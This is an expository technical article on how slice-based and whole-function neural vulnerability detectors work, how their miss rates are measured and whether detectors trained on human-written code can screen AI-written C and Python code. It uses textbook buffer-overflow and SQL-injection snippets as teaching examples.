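# Screening AI-written code with vulnerability detectors trained on human-written code

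## What a vulnerability screen does and how its misses are counted

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read other people's data or run commands on their machines. Software teams search for such flaws before their code goes into use, partly with automatic tools that flag whatever looks dangerous. Since 2018 researchers have built many of these tools as neural networks trained on past flaws, nearly all of them in code that people wrote. Coding assistants, which use language models to write or edit code, now produce a large share of new software, and that code needs checking too. A detector trained on human mistakes may not catch a model's mistakes equally well.

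### Flaws and their catalogues

The textbook flaw in C is a copy into a space that is too small:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

The array `buf` has room for 16 characters, including the zero byte that ends every C string. The library function `strcpy` copies until it reaches that zero byte, however long the string is. A name of 40 characters therefore overwrites the memory next to `buf`, and an attacker who chooses the characters carefully can sometimes make the program run their own code. Checking the name's length before copying it would prevent the overflow.

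Python manages memory on the programmer's behalf, so its typical flaws are of another sort:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

This function pastes the name directly into a database query. Anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as their name makes the query match every user. Passing the name separately from the query text fixes this, because the database then treats the name only as data.

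Both flaws have numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of weakness that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Copying input into a buffer without checking its size is CWE-120, and the database trick, SQL injection, is CWE-89. Some entries are broader, such as CWE-119, which covers memory-buffer errors in general. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records describe individual cases, such as CVE-2014-2263, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, collects the CVE records and gives the CWE number for each.

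The NVD doesn't always list every product that a known flaw affects. Li, Zou and colleagues (2018) presented *VulDeePecker*, which they believed to be the first system to apply deep learning to vulnerability detection. In three open-source products, it found four flaws that the NVD listed only for other products. One was the same FFmpeg flaw, this time in a related program called Libav. Libav's developers had fixed it in a later version, but the NVD had no entry for it in Libav.

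### Four ways of finding flaws

Static analysers apply hand-written rules to source code without running it. Flawfinder, one of the simplest, looks up each function call in a built-in list of risky functions and assigns a risk level from 1 to 5. It flags `strcpy` whether or not an earlier line has checked the length. More elaborate analysers such as CodeQL can trace how data moves through the program.

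Learned detectors use training instead of rules. A neural network receives thousands of code samples labeled vulnerable or safe, and training adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Some detectors take whole functions as input, while others take program slices, which are the statements related to one chosen point, such as the call to `strcpy`.

Sanitizers detect errors while a program runs. The compiler inserts checks around operations such as memory accesses, and the program reports an error when a check fails. The reports are rarely wrong, but they cover only the paths that the test inputs reach. Testers therefore often pair sanitizers with fuzzing, which automatically generates huge numbers of odd inputs.

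Bounded model checkers translate a program into a logical formula and search for an input that violates a stated property, such as "no write past the end of an array". If the search finds a violation, it produces an input that triggers the flaw. If it finishes without finding one, it rules out violations up to a bound, such as a maximum number of iterations per loop. For large programs, even this bounded search can require too much computation.

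A clean result from any of these tools is fairly weak evidence of safety, unless the tool has completed a bounded search. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that the flaws that matter most tend to sit behind long chains of unusual conditions, in error handling or corner cases of parsing, and that no tool with a limited budget can explore them all. He writes that for an automated attacker, "not found" often just means "not reached". A learned detector, by contrast, may well process the flawed lines and classify them as safe, so the value of a clean result depends on how often that happens.

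### Where the screen sits, and what passes through it

A team can run a screen in the editor, where it checks code as someone types or accepts a suggestion. The screen has to be fast there, and the program is usually unfinished. A team can also run it at commit, when a change enters the project's history, or on a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main project. By then the surrounding code is available and a slower check is tolerable. Before a release, testing can take hours.

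Flagged code normally goes to a developer, who fixes the flaw or dismisses the warning. Stricter teams block the merge until someone has done one or the other. Where developers use an AI assistant, the warning can also go back to the model as a request for a repair. Code that passes the screen gets no extra attention. A human reviewer may still catch a flaw that the screen missed, but reviewers are short of time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that code review became a bottleneck once firms adopted coding agents, which carry out whole tasks and submit finished changes. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. False alarms therefore take up time that is already short, and it seems unwise to rely on reviewers to catch the flaws the screen misses.

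Estimates of how much code AI assistants write vary widely, mostly because they count different things. On the code-hosting site GitHub, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, which draws on GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026). The count includes only agents that GitHub could detect, so GitHub treats it as a minimum. Because it counts pull requests, it is also a poor guide to how many lines of code agents write. About 87% of the agent-drafted requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, which Rojas points out can leave a reviewer with more to check.

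Companies usually measure the share of code that AI writes. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), a company statement from April, reported that AI generated 75% of Google's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved all of it. Google did not explain how it calculated the share. DX asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, and their answers averaged about 30% for the first quarter of 2026.

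Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated Python functions in over 30 million GitHub commits instead of relying on self-reports. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of these functions in the United States. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that finding to the end of 2024, and use has grown since. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents in newly created projects more than twice as often as an earlier study had in its sample. These studies don't establish a single share, but at any of these levels AI-written code is a routine part of what a screen in ordinary use checks.

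### Counting the misses

To measure a detector, researchers run it on samples for which they already have labels, the ground truth. A vulnerable sample that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes as safe is a false negative (FN), or miss. A safe sample that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). Suppose two detectors each classify the same 1,000 functions, of which 200 are vulnerable. The counts here are invented:

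| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable and flagged (TP) | 160 | 180 |
| Vulnerable and passed (FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Safe and flagged (FP) | 8 | 34 |
| Safe and passed (TN) | 792 | 766 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 10% |
| Recall | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 4.25% |
| Precision | 95.2% | 84.1% |
| F1 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The measures, worked through for detector A, are these:

- Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 40 / 200 = 20%. This is the share of vulnerable samples that get through.
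- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 160 / 200 = 80%, which is always 1 minus the miss rate.
- False alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 8 / 800 = 1%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 160 / 168 = 95.2%. This is the share of warnings that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 320 / 368 = 87.0%.

F1 is a poor guide for judging a screen, although papers on vulnerability detection often lead with it because it combines precision and recall in one number. Detector A lets through twice as many flaws as detector B, yet their F1 is identical. This is possible because FP and FN enter the simplified formula in the same way, so one false alarm counts exactly as much as one miss. In practice, a false alarm takes somebody a few minutes to check, while a missed flaw may end up in the released product. False alarms still matter, because developers stop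 reading the warnings if there are too many. Li and colleagues take roughly this view. When a designer can't keep both rates low, they would prioritize reducing misses, provided that the false alarm rate doesn't get too high.

A detector's F1 score limits how high its miss rate can be. For a given F1, the miss rate is highest when the detector raises no false alarms. Precision is then 1, F1 is 2 × recall / (1 + recall), and the miss rate is 2(1 − F1) / (2 − F1). This maximum is 23% for an F1 of 87% and 33% for an F1 of 80%. In the buffer-error results of Li and colleagues, the detector had an F1 of 86.6% and missed 18.0% of vulnerable samples, fairly close to the maximum.

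F1 does show gross failures. In the same experiments, VUDDY, a tool that searches for near-copies of known vulnerable functions, raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. But it missed 95.1% of the vulnerable samples, and its F1 was 9.3%. F1 can't distinguish a detector that misses a tenth of the flaws from one that misses a fifth.

F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. If detector A screens a codebase where only 20 functions in 1,000 are vulnerable, with its miss and false-alarm rates unchanged, it catches 16, misses 4 and raises about 10 false alarms. Its precision falls to 62% and its F1 to about 70%, while its miss rate stays at 20%.

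A miss rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything misses nothing. Most learned detectors produce a score and flag whatever lies above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Two detectors with different miss rates could be the same network at two thresholds. The miss rate also depends on the unit counted. Li and colleagues count code gadgets, which are short sequences of statements assembled from slices. A single flaw can make several gadgets count as vulnerable, so the miss rate per gadget can differ from the miss rate per flaw.

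Even a carefully stated miss rate depends on both the detector and the test set. VUDDY's developers had reported a miss rate of 18.2% on one version of the Apache web server, but Li and colleagues measured 95.1%. For VulPecker, another tool that looks for copied flaws, the reported rate was 38% and Li and colleagues measured 89.8%. They attributed both gaps to the different datasets, all of which contained human-written code.

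### Two ways for a miss rate to change

If AI assistants produce more of the kinds of flaw that a detector handles badly, its overall miss rate goes up even though its performance on each kind stays the same. Detectors miss some kinds more often than others. When Li and colleagues trained one network on buffer errors and another on resource-management errors (mistakes in acquiring and releasing things like memory), the first missed 18.0% of the flaws and the second missed 4.7%. Some kinds may never reach the network. VulDeePecker builds its input only around calls to library functions, so it has nothing to classify when the flaw is a missing permission check.

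The other possibility is that familiar flaws look different when a model writes them. The overflow in `greet` could also occur in an explicit copying loop, or after a length check that is off by one. Each version would be a buffer error with the same consequences, but a network trained mostly on examples with a bare `strcpy` might flag only the original. Farhad and Dass (2026) present *LLMVul*, a collection of C and C++ functions that assistants helped to write, and list as a research question whether detectors trained on human-written code generalise to such functions.

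Counting CWE numbers in AI-written and human-written code can indicate whether the two contain different kinds of flaw. Testing whether a flaw's appearance affects detection requires running the same detector, at the same threshold, on human-written and AI-written examples of the same kind of flaw.

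## How a slice-based neural detector works

VulDeePecker, a 2018 detector by Li and colleagues, cuts a program into pieces called code gadgets, and a neural network classifies each gadget, rather than the whole program, as vulnerable or safe. The detector can miss a flaw because the network misjudges a gadget or because the flawed statements never end up in one. The steps before the network therefore matter as much as the network, but the published miss rates count only misjudged gadgets.

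### A function with three flaws

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a C function that copies a user's name into new memory and adds up the digits of a numeric code. The assistant might return something like this invented example:

```c
 1  char *save_user(const char *name, const char *code, int size, int *sum)
 2  {
 3      char digits[8];
 4      char *copy = malloc(size);
 5      int i = 0;
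 6      strcpy(copy, name);
 7      while (code[i] != '\0') {
 8          digits[i] = code[i];
 9          i++;
10      }
11      while (i > 0) {
12          *sum += digits[--i] - '0';
13      }
14      return copy;
15  }
```

Line 4 calls `malloc` to request `size` bytes of memory. If the request fails, `malloc` returns a null pointer, and line 6 writes through it without a check, which usually crashes the program. Line 6 can also overflow, like the `strcpy` in `greet`, if the name needs more than `size` bytes. The loop on lines 7 to 10 is a hand-written version of the same mistake, because it copies all of `code` into `digits`, which has room for only eight characters.

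### From library calls to code gadgets

VulDeePecker first lists the program's calls to library functions, which come with the language or the operating system. These calls are its key points, the places from which it builds slices. `save_user` has two such calls, one to `malloc` and one to `strcpy`.

VulDeePecker chooses the direction of a slice by whether the call takes input directly from outside the program. The function `recv` does, since it reads data from a network connection. Such calls get forward slices, which contain the statements that the incoming data goes on to affect, because the danger comes from what the program later does with that data. `strcpy` and `malloc` take no outside input directly. They get backward slices, which contain the statements that affect their arguments, because those earlier statements can make the call dangerous. Of the 56,902 library calls that Li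 and colleagues extracted, 49,647 were of the kind that gets backward slices.

The slices come from Checkmarx, a commercial static analyser, and follow only data dependencies. One statement is data-dependent on another if it uses a value that the other computes. Working backwards from `strcpy(copy, name)`, the argument `copy` leads to line 4 and from there to the parameter `size` on line 1. The argument `name` leads straight to line 1. VulDeePecker merges the two slices, removes duplicates and puts the statements in their original order. The result is the code gadget for `strcpy`:

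```c
 1  char *save_user(const char *name, const char *code, int size, int *sum)
 4  char *copy = malloc(size);
 6  strcpy(copy, name);
```

Slices can cross from one function into another. If they do, the statements of the calling function come first.

The gadget for `malloc` has only lines 1 and 4. Neither gadget includes the copy loop, because no argument of a library call depends on it. This would change if a later line passed `digits` to `printf`, because the backward slice from `printf` would reach the loop. It would also change if a caller obtained `code` through `recv`, because the forward slice would reach lines 7 and 8. But a new function written by an assistant often has no caller yet, and with `save_user` as it stands, the neural network never receives the loop as input.

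A developer could fix the unchecked `malloc` by adding `if (copy == NULL) return NULL;` after line 4, but both gadgets would stay the same. The new line changes no value that `strcpy` uses, so a slicer that follows only data leaves it out. A length check around `strcpy` would be missing from the `strcpy` gadget for the same reason. VulDeePecker therefore gives the network identical input for a safe and an unsafe version of this code, and the network can't classify both correctly. Li and colleagues deleted identical gadgets with conflicting labels from the dataset.

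### From gadgets to vectors

The next step replaces the names that the programmer chose. Variables become `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on, and functions become `FUN1`, `FUN2` and so on, while library names and keywords stay. The gadget for `strcpy` now looks like this:

```c
char *FUN1(const char *VAR1, const char *VAR2, int VAR3, int *VAR4)
char *VAR5 = malloc(VAR3);
strcpy(VAR5, VAR1);
```

The renaming keeps the network from learning, for example, that variables called `buf` tend to be dangerous. It also shrinks the vocabulary, which in VulDeePecker's dataset fell from 23,464 different tokens (names, keywords, operators and punctuation marks) to 10,480.

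Word2vec, a tool developed for ordinary text, then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It adjusts the vectors until tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors, so `strcpy` and `strcat` would probably end up close together.

The network needs inputs of equal length, and Li and colleagues set that length to 50 tokens. The gadget above has 37, so VulDeePecker puts 13 blocks of zeros in front of it. If a backward gadget is too long, VulDeePecker cuts tokens from the beginning, which preserves the library call at the end. For forward gadgets, it pads or cuts the end instead.

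### The network

VulDeePecker's classifier is a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one token at a time and maintains a memory that it updates at each step. For the token vector x_t at step t, the equations are:

```
i_t = σ(W_xi x_t + W_hi h_(t-1) + W_ci c_(t-1) + b_i)
f_t = σ(W_xf x_t + W_hf h_(t-1) + W_cf c_(t-1) + b_f)
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ tanh(W_xc x_t + W_hc h_(t-1) + b_c)
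o_t = σ(W_xo x_t + W_ho h_(t-1) + W_co c_t + b_o)
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

Here c_t is the memory, h_t is the output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ produces values between 0 and 1, so i_t, f_t and o_t act as gates. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i_t how much new information enters, and the output gate o_t how much of the memory goes into the output. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. With suitable values, the memory can still hold information about `malloc(VAR3)` when the network reaches `strcpy`.

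In a bidirectional LSTM, a second LSTM processes the same gadget from end to start, because statements after a call can matter as well as those before it. A dense layer condenses the combined output, and a softmax layer turns it into a probability for each of the two classes. If the detector classifies the gadget as vulnerable, the gadget's lines show roughly where the flaw is. Two or three LSTM layers worked best in the experiments.

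Slicing takes longer than classification. Li and colleagues measured an average of 354 milliseconds to generate one gadget, while the trained network classified 12,894 gadgets in 156 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds each.

It isn't clear that the network makes much use of token order. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compares VulDeePecker with a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, on VulDeePecker's own buffer-error data. The support vector machine's only input was the three-token runs in each gadget. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, it missed 3.7% of the vulnerable gadgets and VulDeePecker missed 18.2%. If short runs of tokens are enough to beat VulDeePecker's LSTM, the LSTM probably wasn't following how values flow between statements.

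### The published miss rates

VulDeePecker's main results are now mostly of historical interest. It missed 16.1% of vulnerable gadgets and had a false alarm rate of 5.1% on buffer and resource-management errors combined, using gadgets from all library calls. Li and colleagues then kept only the library calls, such as `malloc` and `strcpy`, that Checkmarx's hand-written rules connect with these flaws, 124 for buffer errors and 16 for resource management. The miss rate fell to 6.1%, and the false alarm rate barely changed, at 4.9%.

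The improvement looks smaller once the discarded gadgets count too. The full dataset has 17,725 vulnerable gadgets, and the hand-picked calls account for only 14,692 of them. The other 3,033, or 17.1%, drop out of the calculation. Let d be the share of vulnerable samples that never reach the network, and m the miss rate among those that do. Then

overall miss rate = d + (1 − d) × m.

With d = 17.1% and m = 6.1%, this comes to 22.2%, worse than the 16.1% for all calls. The calculation is pessimistic because a single flaw can appear in several gadgets, so one of the hand-picked calls may still expose it. It also assumes that the test set has the same proportions as the whole dataset. Still, selecting the calls by hand made the remaining task easier, and it's hard to say how many more flaws this helped the detector find.

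### What SySeVR changed

Later in 2018, Li, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *SySeVR*, addressed two of VulDeePecker's weaknesses: slices could start only at library calls, and they ignored control flow. SySeVR starts from any piece of code that fits one of four patterns, which its developers derived from Checkmarx's rules:

- a call to one of 811 library functions
- an array, meaning a variable whose declaration statement contains `[` and `]`
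- a pointer, meaning a variable whose declaration statement contains `*`
- an arithmetic expression, meaning a statement with `=` and at least one variable to the right of it

In `save_user`, `strcpy` fits the call pattern, and `malloc` presumably does too. The variable `digits` is an array and `copy` is a pointer. The parameters on line 1 don't count as pointers, because they aren't in a declaration statement. Lines 8 and 12 both fit the arithmetic pattern, even though line 8 does no arithmetic.

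To build slices, SySeVR uses a program dependency graph. The nodes of this graph are a function's statements and conditions, and its edges are data and control dependencies. Roughly, a statement is control-dependent on a condition that decides whether the statement runs. The exact definition relies on post-domination: node B post-dominates node A if every path from A to the end of the program passes through B. B is control-dependent on A if two things hold:

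- B does not post-dominate A.
- There is a path from A to B on which B post-dominates every node in between.

Line 8, for example, is control-dependent on line 7, because the loop condition determines whether execution enters the loop or skips to line 11. Line 8 is also data-dependent on line 1 for `code`, on line 3 for `digits`, and on lines 5 and 9 for `i`. Slicers generally treat a declaration as the first definition of a variable. Line 12 is data-dependent on line 8.

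SySeVR's backward slices follow both kinds of dependency. Its forward slices follow only data dependency, since following control forwards would pull in many statements that have little to do with the flaw. From line 8, the backward slice collects lines 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The forward slice adds line 12, and then line 11, whose condition uses the value of `i` that line 12 changes. Together they form this gadget:

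```c
 1  char *save_user(const char *name, const char *code, int size, int *sum)
 3  char digits[8];
 5  int i = 0;
 7  while (code[i] != '\0')
 8  digits[i] = code[i];
 9  i++;
11  while (i > 0)
12  *sum += digits[--i] - '0';
```

This slice contains the size of the array, the loop condition and the write, which is everything a person would need to spot the overflow. A slice that starts instead from the declaration of `digits` on line 3 goes forwards to lines 8, 11 and 12 but leaves out the loop condition on line 7.

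The gadget for `copy` contains lines 1, 4, 6 and 14. A null check would appear in it too, because the check uses the value of `copy`. The three flaws therefore fare quite differently in the two systems:

| Flaw | VulDeePecker | SySeVR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked `malloc` (line 4) | In two gadgets, but a null check would change neither | In the gadget for `copy`, where a null check would appear |
| `strcpy` overflow (line 6) | In a gadget that is the same with or without a length check | In a gadget that would include a length check |
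| Copy loop (lines 7 to 10) | In no gadget | In the gadget for line 8, with the array size and the loop condition |

SySeVR encodes gadgets similarly to VulDeePecker, but with a limit of 500 tokens. Each token becomes 30 numbers, so a gadget becomes a vector of 15,000 numbers. When a gadget is too long, SySeVR mostly trims the longer of its two slices, or both ends if both slices are long.

Li and colleagues tried six kinds of network in SySeVR and preferred a bidirectional GRU (gated recurrent unit), which is similar to an LSTM but has fewer gates and no separate memory. The two performed almost equally well when trained on the same 30,000 gadgets. The GRU missed 12.3% of vulnerable gadgets and had a false alarm rate of 2.7%, compared with 12.1% and 2.9% for the LSTM.

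The researchers trained all six networks with and without control dependency, and including it lowered the miss rate by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The GRU's miss rate fell from 31.9% to 12.3%, and its false alarm rate fell slightly. The worked function suggests that this is because the checks that make code safe are often missing from the input without control dependency. A network can still misinterpret the checks when they are included, and the researchers traced many of the remaining misses to the token `if` or the tokens after it.

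With 341,536 training gadgets, the GRU's miss rate fell to 5.6%, at a false alarm rate of 1.4%. VulDeePecker missed 41.8%, but it handles only library calls and the test covered all four patterns. In a fairer test that used only library calls and an LSTM in both systems, VulDeePecker missed 21.7% and SySeVR missed 9.6%.

These figures come from a test set of mostly artificial programs. A later paper, *VulDeeLocator* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2020), found that SySeVR missed 12.2% of vulnerable samples in synthetic and academic programs and 32.0% in real-world ones.

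### Where flaws drop out before classification

A flaw doesn't reach the network if it has no key point, if truncation removes the relevant part of its slice, if the slicer misses a dependency, or if the code doesn't parse.

The copy loop in `save_user` has no key point in VulDeePecker. SySeVR's four patterns cover far more code. They matched the flaws in 13,016 of 13,906 vulnerable programs from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a US government collection of test programs. In the remaining 6.4%, no slice starts from the flaw. Putting d = 6.4% and SySeVR's best miss rate of 5.6% into the formula above gives an overall miss rate of about 11.6%. This figure is rough because d is based on programs and the 5.6% on gadgets, some of them from other sources. Li and colleagues couldn't calculate the coverage for real products because the NVD doesn't give the exact location of each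 flaw.

Truncation can remove the line that decides whether code is safe. Suppose that `save_user` gets a caller:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    int total = 0;
    int n = 16;
    save_user(argv[1], argv[2], n, &total);
}
```

The gadget for `strcpy` now extends into `main`. The header of `main`, the line that sets `n` and the call to `save_user` add 34 tokens to the earlier 37, making 71. VulDeePecker deletes the first 21 to get down to 50, including `int n = 16;`. The remaining tokens show a copy into a buffer of unknown size.

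Such cuts must be common. VulDeePecker's dataset contains 6,166,401 tokens in 61,638 gadgets, about 100 per gadget. Since the network accepts at most 50 tokens from each gadget, at least half of the tokens never reach it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) describes a gadget in which truncation removed everything but the size from the statement that initializes the destination buffer. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* gives an example in which truncation removed the contents of the source string, so its length was lost too. That experiment's preprocessing also replaced numbers with placeholders such as `INT1`, which hid the buffer size. In such cases nobody could tell from the gadget whether the copy overflows. SySeVR's limit of 500 tokens presumably makes such losses much rarer.

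A slicer can also miss dependencies that the source code doesn't spell out. C programmers often write `char digits[CODE_LEN];` and define `CODE_LEN` in a separate header file, so a slicer that analyses each source file alone can't find the array's length. It can miss implicit branches too. Li and colleagues give the example of a `memset` call whose length argument is `N<m?N:99`, where `N` is a macro defined as 100. The expression selects one of two values without an `if` statement for a source-level slicer to follow, and the slicer doesn't identify the value of `N`.

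Their detector VulDeeLocator avoids both problems by slicing intermediate code, a simpler form of the program that a compiler produces before machine code. The compiler has filled in the macros and turned the implicit choice into explicit branches, and VulDeeLocator links the intermediate code of several files before it builds slices. But this only works if the program compiles, and code that an assistant has just suggested in an editor may lack its header files or refer to functions that don't exist yet.

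Source-level slicers must be able to parse code, though it doesn't have to compile. SySeVR relies on Joern, an open-source tool that turns C and C++ code into graphs, and if Joern can't parse the code, there is no graph to slice. *Representation Matters* (2026) describes importing the complete source file into Joern even though only one function is of interest, because the declarations, macros and types elsewhere in the file affect how well the function parses. A screen that receives only the suggested lines lacks that context.

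### Whole functions as graphs or token sequences

Later detectors dropped the key points and took whole functions as input. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) converted each function into a graph. The graph's nodes come from the abstract syntax tree, which breaks code into statements, expressions and finally single tokens. Its edges represent the branches of the tree, control flow, data flow and the order of the tokens in the text. Each node starts with a vector that combines a word2vec encoding of its code with its type, such as "assignment" or "condition".

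Devign then updates the nodes in six rounds. In each round, every node j receives a message a_(j,p) over its edges of each type p. The message is a combination of its neighbours' vectors, with weights that training adjusts separately for each edge type. The network adds up the messages and uses a GRU to update the node's own vector h_j:

h_j(t) = GRU(h_j(t−1), Σ_p a_(j,p)(t−1))

Information travels one edge per round, so after a few rounds the node for the write on line 8 can reflect both the declaration of `digits` and the loop condition. Convolution and pooling layers then pick out the strongest signals across all nodes, and the final layers combine them into a single score for the function.

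Devign's full graph was only slightly better than simpler ones. On the combined data from four C projects, Devign had an accuracy of 72.3% and an F1 of 73.3% with all the edge types, compared with 70.8% and 68.5% with token-order edges alone.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, did without the graph. LineVul splits the function's text into subwords, so that a rare name like `save_user` becomes a few common pieces, and feeds them to CodeBERT, a language model that other researchers had already trained on a large body of code. CodeBERT passes the sequence through 12 blocks that use self-attention:

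Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V (query, key and value) are matrices that the model computes from the token vectors. The product QKᵀ gives a relevance score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key vector, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and softmax turns them into weights. Each token's new vector is a weighted sum of all the tokens' value vectors. The write on line 8 can therefore draw directly on the declaration on line 3, however many tokens lie between them, whereas an LSTM would have to carry that information through its memory. A final linear layer classifies the function. To locate the flaw, LineVul adds up the attention scores of the tokens in each line and ranks the lines by their totals.

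All three flaws in `save_user` reach the network in both detectors, but each detector still loses some code or context:

| Reason for dropping out | VulDeePecker | SySeVR | Devign | LineVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key point | Flaws unconnected to library calls | Flaws outside the four patterns | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise |
| Input too long | Cut to 50 tokens | Cut to 500 tokens | Excludes functions with over 500 nodes | Fixed maximum length |
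| Missed dependency | Drops the statement | Drops the statement | Loses an edge but keeps the statement | Uses no slicer |
| Code doesn't parse | Drops out | Drops out | Drops out | Doesn't arise |
| Relevant code in another function | Slices can reach it | Slices can reach it | Not in the input | Not in the input |

In Devign, Zhou and colleagues removed every function for which Joern failed to produce usable graphs, and another 15% for having more than 500 nodes. A screen that skipped such functions would miss every flaw in them.

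Whole-function detectors also lose context that slices can include. The `strcpy` in `save_user` is harmless if every caller checks the length of the name first, but neither Devign nor LineVul takes the callers as input. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) raises this problem for function-level detectors. If deciding whether a function is vulnerable requires code from outside it, a high score suggests that the detector relies on something other than the flaw. In the paper's experiments, even a simple classifier given only word counts scored well.

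Partly for these reasons, slicing has come back as a way to prepare input for language models. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) presents a more compact successor to code gadgets for finding injection flaws, such as SQL injection. In its experiments, longer inputs made models, especially small ones, less accurate. The compact version outperformed both ordinary slices and whole functions with 28% to 34% fewer tokens. The detector LLMxCPG slices a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax, control flow and dependencies. According to *CausalRepair* (2026), LLMxCPG reduces the code it processes by more than 90%.

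*Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) presents codebadger, a tool that gives language models access to slices and data-flow analysis across a whole repository. In one test it helped a model write a correct patch for a flaw in the libxml2 library on the first attempt. A better model can't make up for a slice that omits the line that determines whether the code is vulnerable, unless the model can request more code.

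## What the training data contains and whose code it is

Li and colleagues trained and tested VulDeePecker on 10,691 C and C++ programs. Only 840 of them, about 8%, came from production software with flaws listed in the NVD. The other 9,851 were test cases from SARD, the US government's collection of flawed programs. So "human-written" training data can consist mostly of short test cases, many of them generated from templates. Later datasets draw on real projects, but their labels are much less reliable.

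### SARD and the Juliet suite

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD) in 2005 to give people who build or use code-checking tools a collection of programs with known bugs. In 2018, the year VulDeePecker appeared, SARD had just over 170,000 programs, most of them automatically generated and only hundreds written by hand (Black, *A Software Assurance Reference Dataset*). By April 2024, it had over 450,000 (Black, 2025, *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*).

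Most SARD programs are synthetic, a page or two of code written or generated purely for testing. The handwritten ones include 69 examples from a textbook on secure coding. Other SARD programs are production software, such as the network tool Wireshark, or production software with injected bugs. In one project of the latter kind, the injected snippets weren't connected to the host program's data flow, and NIST judged that they didn't resemble real programmers' bugs.

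The best-known part of SARD is Juliet, a suite from the US National Security Agency (NSA). NIST dates its first release to December 2010. The NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012) explains how most of the cases came about. Developers wrote a source file for a type of flaw, and a template engine then wrapped the flaw in different control and data flows. Version 1.2 has 61,387 C and C++ cases for 1,617 types of flaw, or about 38 per type. Two neighbouring cases might look like this invented pair:

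```c
void copy_01_bad(void) {
    char buf[10];
    strcpy(buf, "AAAAAAAAAAAAAAA");
}

void copy_02_bad(void) {
    char buf[10];
    if (1) {
        strcpy(buf, "AAAAAAAAAAAAAAA");
    }
}
```

Most cases also contain a "good" function that does something similar without the flaw.

This design suits static analysers, for which the NSA built the suite. The suite is riskier as training data, and Black advises "the greatest care" in using it that way. Function names correlate strongly with the labels, so a model can learn to predict the label from the name instead of the flaw. VulDeePecker avoids this by renaming functions, but a detector that takes the raw text doesn't. The cases are also so similar that the suite is less varied than it appears. The NSA warned that tools may report flaws in such simple code that they would rarely report in natural code.

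Juliet is hard to classify as either human-written or AI-written code. Most of its cases were generated from templates by a conventional program, not a language model. The people who wrote the templates also put the flaws in on purpose, whereas a programmer who overflows a buffer by accident usually believes the code is fine, and the surrounding lines tend to reflect that belief.

### Big-Vul and Devign

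Zhou and colleagues criticised artificial code of this kind as far simpler than real programs. Their dataset, which shares the name Devign with their detector, draws on four large C projects: the Linux kernel, the emulator QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. They searched the projects' histories for commits whose messages contained security-related words such as "injection", and found 48,687. Four security researchers then decided by hand which of these fixed a vulnerability, spending 600 hours on two rounds of labelling and cross-checking, or about 44 seconds per commit.

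The vulnerable samples were functions that a vulnerability fix changed, taken as they were before the fix. The safe samples were functions that the remaining commits changed, also taken as they were before the change. Filtering left 27,652 vulnerable and 31,313 safe functions, but the researchers released the data for only two of the four projects.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, built a larger collection called Big-Vul without labelling each commit by hand. Their scripts went through the CVE entries from 2002 to 2019 and followed the links to public code repositories. For Chrome, whose entries don't link directly to the code, the scripts took bug numbers from the release notes and searched for them in the commit history. Big-Vul covers 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 CWE types in 348 projects.

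Big-Vul covers many projects, but Chrome, Linux and Android account for 70% of its vulnerable functions, and Chrome alone for 42%. It has 11,823 vulnerable functions and 253,096 safe ones, a very different balance from Devign's, so F1 scores on the two datasets can't be compared directly.

### From a patch to a label

Production code doesn't come with labels, so researchers derive them from patches, in roughly these steps:

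1. Find a commit that fixes a vulnerability, through a CVE record or the commit message.
2. Compare the code before and after the commit.
3. Label the older version of the changed code as vulnerable.
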